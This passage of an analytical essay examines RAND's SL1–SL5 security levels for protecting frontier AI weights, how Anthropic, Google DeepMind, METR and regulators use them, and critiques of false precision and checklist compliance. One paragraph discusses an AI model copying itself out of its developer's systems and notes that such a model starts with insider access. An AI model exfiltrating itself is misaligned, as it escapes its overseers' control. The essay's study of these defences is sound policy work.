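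Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations, for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams. In both cases, Anthropic thinks adequate protection would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

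Anthropic's plan for itself contains no RAND level. For the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing measures for ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, on Anthropic's own scale), applied to more uses of the model. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders and insiders controlled by a state from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard covers. It reasoned that criminals were more likely to gain dangerous capabilities by tricking a public model than by stealing its weights, and that few employees could steal them. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception for sophisticated insiders, so despite the shared number, a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

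Anthropic explains the split as a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. This argument applies less well to security than to pausing, because a company that protects its weights from theft reduces the risk from its own model whatever its rivals do. It still applies in part, because strict isolation slows research and could allow rivals to catch up.

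SL4 could still become a condition for Anthropic in two scenarios, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning a model that has passed the automated research threshold.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its industry recommendations, and will delay development until it has one or no longer has a significant lead.
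- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

Anthropic concedes that it will often not know whether either scenario applies. The two scenarios also leave a large gap between them. If several competitors are close behind and one of them has poor security, Anthropic has no obligation to reach SL4, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. Published estimates put no leading developer at SL4, so the industry may well fall into this gap when the first such model appears.

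The recommended level can also change for political reasons. Anthropic wants developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. If two states joined an enforceable agreement, neither would need to treat the other as a likely thief, so the level could fall even if the model stayed the same. A company could then lower its target because it trusted the agreement, and someone would need to check that the trust was justified.

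### Who accepts the argument

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the company has assessed a risk adequately. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve.

Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer when its risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete report and can publish disagreements, but can't veto the decision. Another outside review, roughly once a year, examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether the results were good.

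Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The objection is strong against the policy as it stands, though Anthropic's decision would be harder to defend if an outside reviewer publicly rejected the argument. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. An SL4 recommendation judged that way would have an outside assessor but no fixed list of controls.

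Anthropic's public goal, set out in its October 2026 roadmap, is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The list is not tied to a RAND level. Anthropic also says that security depends on the weakest link, so a majority is a poor measure of progress because the unfinished items could include the weakest one.

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks its own systems could plausibly do as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the security goal may still be unfinished, and meeting it wouldn't establish that Anthropic had reached SL4. By October, Anthropic had begun to explore extreme security by building prototypes of its main workflows under such conditions and listing the controls they would need, but it had done little on the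 matching physical protections.

### Definitions without benchmarks

Google and Anthropic have both adopted RAND's attacker categories but not its list of security measures. Google supports that choice by quoting RAND's disclaimer about the benchmarks. Anthropic says specifying controls for future models proved "overly rigid", so it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should cover.

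This is good evidence for RAND's defence. Security teams at two leading developers have kept the freedom to choose their measures, and one cites the disclaimer as its reason. But this freedom makes their claims harder for outsiders to check. Google writes that its level 3 "may include" measures to prevent anyone from reaching the weights alone, strengthen infrastructure and stop data from leaving. An assessor could work through RAND's 2026 list of controls for SL3, but would have to ask Google what its own level 3 contains.

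Google also relies partly on the levels to prevent an AI model from copying itself out of the company's systems, a danger RAND's framework wasn't specifically designed to address. Google acknowledges this and says the framework is the most useful reference available. That's a reasonable choice for a company that needs a scale now. But a model already running inside the company starts with access that most of RAND's outside attackers would have to gain first, so a level that stops a criminal gang may not stop the model.

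*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds provisions on weight security in 11 of 12 company policies. Nine policies, including those of OpenAI, Meta and xAI, set capability thresholds that a company could tie to a security level. A policy can protect weights without naming a level, though, and Nevo objected that the second version of OpenAI's framework committed to no concrete security measures.

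### How a voluntary level reaches a regulator

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose models, connected to the AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, is meant to help companies write the documents the Code calls for. It draws mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, and the November 2025 version also uses SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.

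In the August 2025 version, METR makes a RAND level a condition for developing certain models. One of its risk tiers covers a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. The developer tests whether the model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must meet "the RAND SL3 security goal". Google recommends level 2+ for a model that gives major help with cyberattacks, though the two thresholds describe slightly different capabilities.

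METR also shows why a threshold that applies before development is hard to use, because a company has to predict before training whether a model will reach the tier. METR asks for estimates of when models will reach higher tiers, and for lighter tests during development, including each time effective computing power doubles. If a test shows that the model has already reached the tier, its weights should have had SL3 protection from the start. The company can then halt development, but it can't recover anything already stolen.

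The SL3 condition is METR's own example. METR tells developers that the Code doesn't require these tiers or the measures attached to them, that they may choose others, and that the measures may not be sufficient. Nor does METR present the document as its view of an ideal framework. According to METR, signatories do commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, meaning one at the forefront of research and practice, and to describing the measures they have in place or plan. They could use RAND's levels to do this or leave them out.

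A company that writes SL3 into its framework gives the regulator something specific to ask about, even if the regulator didn't choose the level and nobody has certified it. If the company said it wouldn't train a certain kind of model below SL3 and then did, the regulator could ask whether it had kept to its own framework. A company that foresees this may prefer vaguer wording, so making voluntary commitments enforceable could discourage companies from naming levels at all.

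The levels could also enter law through California's SB 53. A clause METR quotes requires large frontier developers to describe how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". RAND's benchmarks are not a national or international standard, but they might count as consensus best practice at SL1 and SL2, where RAND's experts largely agreed. The case is much weaker at SL4 and SL5, where the stakes are highest and the experts disagreed most.

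The legal weight of a level may also depend on which document contains it. The GovAI review notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks to meet their obligations under California and EU rules, while Google appears to use one document for both its voluntary policy and legal compliance. Google's recommended levels are therefore in a document that also helps explain how it meets some of its legal duties. Anthropic's SL4 recommendation is in a voluntary policy, and the company addresses regulatory requirements that go further in other documents. If regulators hold companies to what they have published, Google's more qualified wording could bind it more than Anthropic's higher recommendation binds Anthropic.

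### RAND's options for enforcement

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines what it would take to enforce security requirements on AI developers. It draws on interviews with experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and on seven US compliance regimes that federal agencies or industry bodies set up because they believed market forces alone wouldn't produce adequate security.

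Regimes that neglected leadership, security requirements, verification or enforcement were less effective and had more frequent gaps. RAND's levels provide draft security requirements but do not cover leadership, verification or enforcement. A government that adopted SL3 or SL4 by name would still have to decide who checks compliance, how often, and what happens to a company that fails.

The team also recommended involving the people affected and matching requirements to each organisation's risk and capacity, which a graded scale makes easier. It then set out three possible compliance regimes and a fourth option with no compliance regime. The ratings below are the researchers' judgements, informed by the case studies and interviews.

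| Option | Who would run it | Checks | Consequences of failing | Security achieved and likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the US Commerce Department, created by Congress | Inspections, audits and government penetration tests | Graduated penalties, up to suspension of operations | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | The US General Services Administration, by extending its cloud security programme, FedRAMP | Audits by outside assessors and regular scans | Loss of permission to serve federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
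| Industry certification | A consortium with committees for standards and disputes | Outside audits, committee review and a public register | Loss of the certificate and public disclosure | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company, with government intelligence, expertise and testing available | No common checks | None | Low | Light |

The trade-offs depend mostly on whether developers can opt out. Only government-enforced standards cover every high-risk developer, so the regulator can set demanding requirements, including protection against states. A developer can avoid the federal programme by not selling to the government, and the industry scheme by not joining, so both might have to keep their requirements mild enough to attract developers. Mitch and colleagues think one advantage of the industry scheme is that developers who helped write the rules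 may follow them more meaningfully.

They conclude that the choice depends mainly on how dangerous people expect AI to become. People who expect catastrophic harm have good reason to accept the heavier burden of government enforcement, while those who expect less harm may prefer the lighter options.

RAND's summary of these options doesn't tie any of them to SL1 to SL5, although the government-enforced version includes goals for protection against states, as SL4 and SL5 do. Mitch and colleagues thank Nevo, who led the work on the levels, for strategic direction and advice on the study's scope and methods. Nevo therefore helped work out how certification and penalties might operate, although this doesn't make the levels a certification scheme. The phrase "never meant as a certificate" describes the 2024 document and doesn't imply that its authors oppose certificates.

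### What thresholds do to the defence

Neither the company policies nor the METR draft uses a security level as a certificate, which supports RAND's account of its own work. Several of these documents use a level as a threshold or target, and they differ mainly in who can excuse a company that falls short.

| Text | Level named | Use | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | 2+, 3 or 4, depending on the capability | Threshold for development and release, with broad exceptions | Google |
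| Anthropic's industry recommendations | Roughly SL4 | Target for all developers | Ideally third parties |
| Anthropic's competitor commitments | None directly; they refer to the recommendations above | Threshold in two scenarios | Anthropic |
| METR's example framework | SL3 | Threshold before developing certain models | The imaginary developer, possibly with outside assessors |
| SB 53, in the clause METR quotes | None | None | None for levels |
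| RAND's industry certification option | None | Certificate, if anyone adopts the scheme | Outside auditor and committee |

The levels aren't a pass-fail certificate, but that answers only part of the concern. Before a company trains or releases a model, someone still has to decide whether its security is good enough, and that decision can have serious consequences for the public even if no assessor is involved.

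By judging the thresholds themselves, the companies avoid the rigidity of certification but lose its independent check. An outside assessor can be careless or follow a list too literally, but usually has less to gain than the developer from approving a profitable model.

A company could keep much of that flexibility and still make its threshold meaningful. It would name the attackers it means to stop, say whether it is using RAND's definition or a particular list, and let an outside tester try to steal the weights, including with an insider's access. It could still go ahead below the recommended level, but only if the board approved and the company told the regulator which attackers could probably succeed and why it accepted the risk. If Google followed these rules, using its exception for security that it "otherwise" judges adequate would leave a record that outsiders could challenge.

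## Does the reply answer the charge of false precision?

Google's framework recommends level 3 for some models and level 4 for others, and METR's example framework would bar a company from developing certain models until it reached level 3. Such rules work only if someone can tell one level from the next. Critics object that the evidence behind the levels is too coarse to distinguish them, and that numbering them from 1 to 5 makes them look like measurements.

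### The case against a single digit

The objection begins with the 190 feasibility scores. Each is what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. A reader who sees a 3 can't tell whether the experts agreed that the attacker's chance was about even, or whether half thought the attack easy and half thought it impossible. RAND describes the main disagreements in words but gives no spread for individual scores.

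The experts largely agreed about everyday digital attacks, such as those using stolen passwords or outdated software, but gave very different answers about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence operations and hard-to-reach networks. Two of the most disputed attacks were side-channel attacks, which pick up secrets from a machine's emissions or timing, and the use of large stocks of undisclosed software flaws. Most experts agreed only that the uncertainty about AI-specific attacks was substantial.

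Opinions also converged much more for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are supposed to stop.

Expert disagreement about the benchmarks follows the same pattern. At SL3 it was modest. Some experts wanted the level slightly stricter or looser, and others would have added or removed a few measures. At SL4 and SL5, some thought SL3 measures were already enough, while others thought nothing would stop OC5.

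Averaging works badly with a disagreement like this. Companies don't need SL4 or SL5 if the first group is right, and no company can reach SL5 if the second is. A benchmark halfway between them might match neither group's view, yet it is numbered just like SL1, on which the experts mostly agreed.

### Two, four and eight layers

Some figures in the benchmarks look even more exact, such as RAND's two, four and eight independent security layers for SL3, SL4 and SL5. A layer counts as independent if the company believes it would hold even if an attacker completely defeated all the others. Testers should check each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system.

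RAND adds layers because stronger attackers have more undisclosed software flaws. OC3 attackers have them occasionally, OC4 attackers have many, and OC5 attackers can produce them at a high pace. That supports adding layers at each level, but it doesn't explain why the number should double.

If each of *k* layers fails independently with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is *q*ᵏ. The table uses an assumed *q* of 30 per cent. The last column adds a 1 per cent chance that a single cause defeats every layer at once, such as a dishonest administrator who controls them all.

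| Layers | All fail independently | With a 1% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 1.0% |

Going from four layers to eight makes theft more than 100 times less likely without the shared failure, but with it the chance falls only from 1.8 to 1.0 per cent, and the company would do better to reduce the risk from the administrator. The right number of layers depends on how independent they actually are, but RAND asks only that the company believe they are independent.

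Other figures have similar problems. At SL3, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights with strict limits on output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. These round numbers are probably a compromise between the experts who wanted access cut to the low tens and those who didn't.

At SL4, RAND suggests capping the data that leaves the secure area at, for example, 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, but says that setting the threshold more accurately needs more research. At that rate a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole file. But a compressed or partial copy might be useful enough, so RAND advises in its notes on SL3 treating the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the file. If a company applied the 5 per cent to the full file instead, a thief could take a useful copy in two years.

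### How RAND calibrated the insight levels

RAND had a chance to strengthen the method when it extended the levels to research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sent definitions and worksheets to twenty experts, then held a two-day workshop in San Francisco two weeks later, in May 2025. Ten of the experts took part in person and ten remotely in their own time.

The gap scores come from the experts' yes-or-no answers and compare attackers with defences on a five-point scale. Suppose 16 of the 20 experts think OC4 attackers could carry out a certain attack, and 8 think the draft measures for level 4 would deal with it. If the scale runs evenly from 1 for no votes to 5 for 20 votes, the attackers score 4.2 and the defences 2.6. The gap of 1.6 suggests that the draft is too weak against that attack.

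Before settling the levels, the team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and collected comments on the draft, including from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum. Used like this, gap scores are a sensible way to find the parts of a draft that need another look.

The scores are much less useful as measurements. If all 20 experts thought an attack had a 30 per cent chance of success and counted that as feasible, it would score 5. If ten thought success certain and ten thought it impossible, the attack would score 3, although the average estimate of its chances would be higher, at 50 per cent. In RAND's 2024 table, a 5 stands for a chance above 80 per cent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they adapted the 2024 method, and they report feasibility on the same scale of 1 to 5, so readers could easily mistake a count of votes for a probability.

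The small number of experts adds more uncertainty. One person's change of mind moves a score by 0.2. If the 20 were a random sample of a larger pool of experts, a score of 3 would have a margin of error of about 0.9 in either direction. They weren't a random sample, so the true margin is harder to estimate. The team's table of participants lists only one specialist in supply chain attacks and one in AI research, although a main finding was that almost any attacker could exploit the software supply chain.

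Outsiders can't check how much these problems matter. The team refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation (dividing secrets among separate groups of staff), and no other appendix is devoted to the scores.

### What RAND claims for its scale

RAND replies that it never claimed the precision its critics attack. It describes the attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, "not step changes between completely distinct groups". It calls the levels and benchmarks a "rough tool" for relating security measures to likely results, expects to correct them, and invites discussion of what each level should include. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their version a "preliminary framework". Critics know how deeply the experts disagreed because both reports describe the disagreements.

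The digits only rank the levels. SL4 is stronger than SL2 but not twice as strong, and the step from 2 to 3 needn't equal the step from 3 to 4. Someone who averages the levels of two data centres is misusing the scale, and it isn't fair to blame RAND for that.

The reply is weaker on the direction of the errors. RAND thought its scores might understate the threat, partly because capable states probably have methods that security experts don't know about. But people who hear that an estimate is rough may assume that it is as likely to be too high as too low. RAND also assumes that the state attacker is foreign and works in secret. A company whose own government uses its powers to spy on domestic firms would have a much harder time protecting its weights than the scores imply.

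A coarse scale can still be useful if people know roughly what each level means. Here the wording of the definitions causes more trouble than the numbers assigned to the levels.

### How often "likely" is

An SL4 system "can likely thwart most" OC4 operations, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can each carry out more than 100 of these a year. The table shows the chance that at least one succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

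| Share of attempts the system stops | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9.5% |

Each of these systems would stop most OC4 operations, so each could meet the definition of SL4. A system that stopped only 60 of the 100 would meet it too. But over 100 attempts, the owner of the first system would almost certainly lose the weights, while the owner of the third would probably keep them.

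The 100 operations are the total one state can mount against all its targets, so a single AI company would normally face far fewer. But even with ten attempts, the chance of theft ranges from 1 to 40 per cent. A minister can't tell from the definition which of these risks a company at SL4 faces.

Attempts on one company aren't independent either, and this changes the result even more. If "95 per cent" is the chance that the system has no weakness OC4 attackers could use, the attempts would mostly succeed or fail together, and the chance of theft would stay near 5 per cent whether the state tried once or 100 times. The true figure is probably between 5 and 99.4 per cent, partly because attackers learn from their failures. RAND doesn't say whether "likely" refers to the system or to each attempt.

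RAND could have put a figure in the definition, but hardly anyone could have checked it. To be 95 per cent confident that a system stops at least 95 per cent of attacks, testers would have to attack it 59 times and fail every time. To be equally confident that it stops at least 99 per cent, they would have to fail 299 times in a row. The next table multiplies these numbers by the largest budget in each attacker class.

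| Attacker class | Budget for one operation | 59 tests | 299 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | $59,000 | $299,000 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | $590,000 | $3 million |
| OC3 | $1 million | $59 million | $299 million |
| OC4 | $10 million | $590 million | $3 billion |
| OC5 | $1 billion | $59 billion | $299 billion |

Testers can save money by starting inside the system. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends giving them the design, the code and an employee's credentials. But a test that starts there gives little evidence of how often attackers would get that far. At Nevo's proposed rate of one staged attack per quarter, 59 tests would take almost 15 years, and the system and its attackers would change long before then.

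A company could therefore back up a numerical claim about SL1 or SL2 with direct evidence. At SL4 and SL5 a figure would be mostly opinion, so leaving it out was the more honest choice. A company would need tests on this scale even to show that it met Dean's figure for level 3, a 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC3 attempt.

### Two commenters try to pin down SL5

People who use the levels often have to supply the missing numbers themselves. In the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called for "fully state proof security" and named SL5 as the level. Another commenter, jbash, replied that no such security exists and asked "Which SL5?", since other security schemes also have numbered levels.

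The first commenter dropped the word "fully" and explained that even a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. They wrote that RAND's SL5 roughly corresponded to this.

At first, jbash took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's top three goals of any kind, alongside its own survival, and ruled out protection at that level. The first commenter clarified that they meant one of the top three cyberattacks of the year and quoted the definition of OC5. That made the claim more modest, but jbash still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use against such an attack for two years.

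jbash also complained that RAND had left out many standard spying techniques. There is some support for this: the 2026 list of attacks includes seduction as a separate entry, and the 2024 list does not. But RAND did cover bribery, extortion, planted employees and eavesdropping, and said that it expected capable states to have methods missing from its list.

The first commenter's figures are a personal interpretation, since RAND's definition of SL5 gives no probability or time period. They are also less reassuring than they seem, because if three states each made one such effort independently, the chance that at least one succeeded within two years would be between 27 and 49 per cent.

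Adding the figures still improved the conversation. "SL5" alone did not specify the scheme, the attacker, the period or the odds. Once the first commenter supplied all four, the two could disagree about a specific claim. Neither had evidence that could settle it, which is unsurprising, since some of RAND's own experts were as pessimistic about OC5 as jbash.

### Where a rough scale is good enough

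RAND's reply mostly succeeds when the levels are used as a shared vocabulary. The levels are coarse, but so are many of the questions people use them to discuss. For example, estimates that no leading developer has reached SL4 don't depend on the exact number of security layers. The number is misleading when people use it to distinguish companies with similar security, particularly around SL3, where RAND's experts differed over only a few measures. People discussing SL5 should state the time period and odds they have in mind, as the LessWrong commenter eventually did.

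Planning also tolerates rough estimates, because a company mainly needs to know which measures will take years. Being wrong by a year about when the measures will be needed affects the schedule more than whether SL5 should have seven layers or eight. The disagreement among the experts is a more serious problem. A company that starts a shielded building now is betting that the experts who think SL3 is enough for everyone are wrong. If the more pessimistic experts are right, the building won't stop the top class of operation, though it may still help against weaker ones. The bet looks reasonable for a model whose theft could cause great harm, but the company should know that the building may prove unnecessary or insufficient.

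The reply is less useful for spending decisions. To decide whether a fifth security layer is worth more than better screening of administrators, a company needs to know how much each would reduce the risk. If the benchmark is only rough, as the reply says, it can't provide those estimates. False precision is most dangerous here, because a budget has to contain exact amounts, and a finance director who sees "eight independent security layers" may assume that someone calculated the benefit of the eighth.

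The reply is least convincing when a level triggers an obligation. A threshold on a continuum can be reasonable. Governments set speed limits even though driving just above the limit is hardly more dangerous than driving just below it. But the police can measure a car's speed, and nobody has an equivalent instrument for SL3 or SL4. If a company has to stop training a model when its security is below SL3, two honest assessors might disagree about whether it has to stop, and calling the scale a rough guide doesn't settle their disagreement.

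A rule could avoid some of this by requiring something an assessor can observe. For example, it could require that an outside team with an employee's credentials has tried for three months to copy the weights and failed. Passing wouldn't prove that the system stops 95 per cent of OC3 operations, but the company and the regulator could at least agree on whether it had passed.

A rule for SL4 would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. Few companies could train a model that requires SL4 if they had to show that OC4 operations would probably fail, and few would ever have to stop if the regulator had to show that those operations would succeed. Because a full set of tests could cost up to $590 million, the burden of proof would probably decide more cases than the definition of SL4.

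## Does the reply answer the charge of checklist compliance?

Nobody can directly measure whether a system would stop OC3 or OC4 operations, so critics expect assessors to count its security measures instead, and companies to try to raise that count. A company could then have every measure on the list and still not stop a determined thief from reaching the weights.

### How a list can crowd out security

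Suppose an AI company has promised its board that it will reach SL3 by December. In October its engineers notice that contractors' accounts can open an internal tool that lists unreleased models. The benchmark covers this only through a general rule that each account should have the least access it needs, and the company marked that item complete months ago. Fixing the tool would delay the decoy systems, which are still unfinished on the checklist, so the engineers leave it, and the company meets its target while contractors can still open the tool.

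RAND acknowledged that prescriptive frameworks carry this danger. A critic on LessWrong argued that the problem goes deeper, because documents defining security levels tend to equate security with enforcing a policy, and even perfect enforcement is no help if nobody can write a perfect policy. For example, a company might strictly enforce a rule against copying weights to laptops, then lose them through a backup server that the rule didn't cover.

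### Tests and outside reviews in the benchmarks

Supporters can answer that a company that ticks every box but couldn't stop a criminal gang was never at SL3, and that RAND lets companies use other means. The benchmarks also include increasingly demanding tests that could find holes the lists missed:

- SL1: the company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year.
- SL2: outsiders review the system, and the company runs a programme for researchers who report vulnerabilities.
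- SL3: an elite outside team with substantial funding tests the defences, including against a dishonest employee, and testers try to get into the buildings.
- SL4: the testers include people with experience of intelligence agencies, and the company makes automated and manual attempts to take its own weights.
- SL5: the company also hunts for crucial software flaws that nobody has yet disclosed.

The reply answers the charge well as far as the document itself is concerned. A company can satisfy a password rule on paper, but it can't easily fake an elite team's failure to steal the weights. The danger is that a company counts running a test as compliance, whatever the test finds.

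Checklist compliance has happened under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Compliance Cautions* that the version they examined set no deadline for fixing flaws found in penetration tests. An assessor told them that organisations often put off the repairs, then assign one or two people to the work for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. RAND is stricter about its independent security layers, counting the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. The other tests need a similar rule.

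The freedom to use other means also has a drawback. The LessWrong critic, who used to work in formal security, recalled telling organisations the only way to get the assurance they wanted. They would refuse, then usually adopt a much weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent. RAND's flexibility helps a company that has found a better measure, but it also helps a company pass off a cheaper measure as equivalent, so someone independent has to judge which it is.

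### Compliance schemes inside the levels

The benchmarks are also less separate from compliance schemes than the reply suggests, because RAND built several such schemes into them.

| Level | Outside scheme | What RAND includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | The "Traditional" stage |
| SL2 | The CISA model; NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | The "Initial" stage; compliance with the framework |
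| SL3 | The CISA model; NIST SP 800-171; CMMC Level 3 | The "Advanced" stage; the SP 800-171 measures or equivalent; the CMMC measures in future |
| SL4 | The CISA model; SLSA; FedRAMP High | The "Optimal" stage; SLSA Level 3 for all software; compliance with FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | US rules for Top Secret and specially restricted intelligence | Equivalent protection |

"Zero trust" means that a system checks every user and device, even those already inside the company's network.

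RAND's wording mostly requires the security measures in outside standards without requiring certification. At SL3 a company can use an equivalent to SP 800-171, and at SL5 it needs equivalent protection but not government approval. The FedRAMP entry goes further because it requires compliance with a scheme that has its own assessors.

Borrowing is practical because many security staff already know these schemes and auditors have experience checking them. But SP 800-171 protects sensitive government information held by contractors, and FedRAMP covers cloud services for federal agencies. Neither deals with someone copying a model by sending it large numbers of queries, so RAND had to add its own measures for that.

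The schemes also change without RAND's involvement. In May 2024, the month RAND published its report, NIST released the third revision of SP 800-171, which has 97 requirements. The Pentagon continued to use the second revision, which has 110. Two companies could each claim to meet this line of the SL3 benchmark while following different lists of requirements.

### What remains after perfect compliance

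To test the critics' central claim, Stevens and colleagues assumed that an organisation followed a security standard exactly and did nothing more, then looked for the problems that would remain.

Six researchers averaging 14 years' experience in digital security examined three US standards line by line. They kept a problem only if everyone reviewing that standard agreed on it. Four practitioners then judged 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed a problem if they had seen it cause security concerns in practice, and called it plausible if they thought it could do so elsewhere.

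| Standard | What it protects | Controls | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Practitioners' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 confirmed, 1 plausible, 2 rejected |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | The North American electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 confirmed, 7 plausible, 1 rejected |

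Practitioners confirmed 36 of the 49 problems, or 73 per cent. That share probably doesn't hold for all 148, because the researchers deliberately gave the practitioners most of the serious ones.

Some of the rules made security worse. The tax standard required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages them to write the new ones down near their desks. RAND's SL2 benchmark lists changing passwords every several months among its example rules, so it may repeat this mistake. PCI DSS added audit checks for companies that had installed certain optional monitoring tools, which gave companies a reason not to install them.

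Fines can have a similar effect. The grid regulator could fine a company up to $1 million a day, even for violations the company had reported itself. One practitioner who helped write the grid standards thought this discouraged companies from looking for weaknesses beyond the required minimum.

All four practitioners had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST insists that nobody should use its compliance programmes this way. This is probably the best evidence against relying on RAND's disclaimers, since auditors ignored similar ones from NIST.

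Compliance also took a lot of work. New York City's cyber security agency spent about four months preparing for one tax-data audit, and another organisation assigned 10 per cent of its workforce to compliance. Auditors certified the retailer Target under PCI DSS in September 2013, two months before it suffered a large data breach.

The study doesn't show that organisations would be safer without standards, because it didn't count breaches or compare organisations that followed a standard with ones that didn't. It also examined each document in isolation, although New York's agency had already closed some of the holes with measures the tax standard didn't require, such as an automatic alert whenever a new device joined its network. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) found that organisations under mandatory programmes add their own measures to fill actual or perceived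 gaps. A checklist therefore doesn't always stop people from thinking, though an organisation with less money or a weaker security team may do only what the auditor checks.

### When advice becomes a requirement

The US biosafety manual resembles RAND's levels more closely than these standards do. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health first published it in 1984. It describes four levels of laboratory containment and is meant as advice. Federal rules later gave it some legal weight. They require laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens to have a written safety plan suited to the risk, and direct them to consider the manual when writing it.

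The advice has become only partly binding, since the law requires a plan but leaves some choice about the measures. This is close to what RAND's supporters want, but it can still go wrong. In 2014, staff at a high-containment CDC laboratory sent anthrax samples to laboratories with less protection, wrongly believing the bacteria were dead. Dozens of workers may have been exposed. One accident is little evidence of the manual's overall effect, but the laboratory's high containment level didn't help once the anthrax had left the room, just as a high security level doesn't protect the forgotten copy of the weights in RAND's example.

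FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has always been binding. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules that have passed laboratory tests and received a certificate. In the programme's early years, NIST reported that laboratories had found security flaws in about half of the modules they tested, and manufacturers could then fix these flaws before selling the modules.

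A certificate covers only the part the laboratory tested. In 2010 the German security firm SySS unlocked certified encrypted USB drives from several manufacturers by exploiting the password program on the user's computer, which was outside the certified module. Certification can also delay repairs, because a manufacturer that changes a module may need new approval, and some buyers then have to choose between the certified version and the safer, repaired one.

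Rewarding companies for following advice can turn it into a fixed standard as effectively as requiring them to follow it. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. RAND had cited that framework as an example of flexible guidance, so flexible wording doesn't prevent a document from acquiring legal force. If a state gave AI developers similar protection for meeting SL3, they would have good reason to meet the benchmark and much less reason to exceed it.

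### When nobody checks

Critics who complain about box-ticking usually want less emphasis on formal compliance. The opposite complaint is that the levels put too little emphasis on it, since a company can easily claim SL3 if nobody checks.

The Pentagon's experience with its contractors supports this complaint. Its contracts required many of them to implement SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, but largely let them attest to their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently implementing the required controls. The Pentagon then developed CMMC, under which outside assessors certify many contractors and government assessors check those at Level 3. It began phasing CMMC into contracts in November 2025, and outside certification is due to become much more common from November 2026. It's too early to know whether contractors have become harder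 to hack.

SP 800-171 was a requirement before CMMC existed. CMMC certification added a check on whether contractors were telling the truth about meeting it, which is separate from whether the requirement was any good.

A company can expect to profit from overstating its security level whenever the benefit of the false claim, *G*, is greater than *c* × *P*, where *P* is the penalty and *c* is the probability of facing it. Suppose that falsely claiming SL3 wins a contract worth $20 million in profit. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter the company. At 50 per cent, it has to exceed only $40 million, and if nobody checks, no penalty is large enough.

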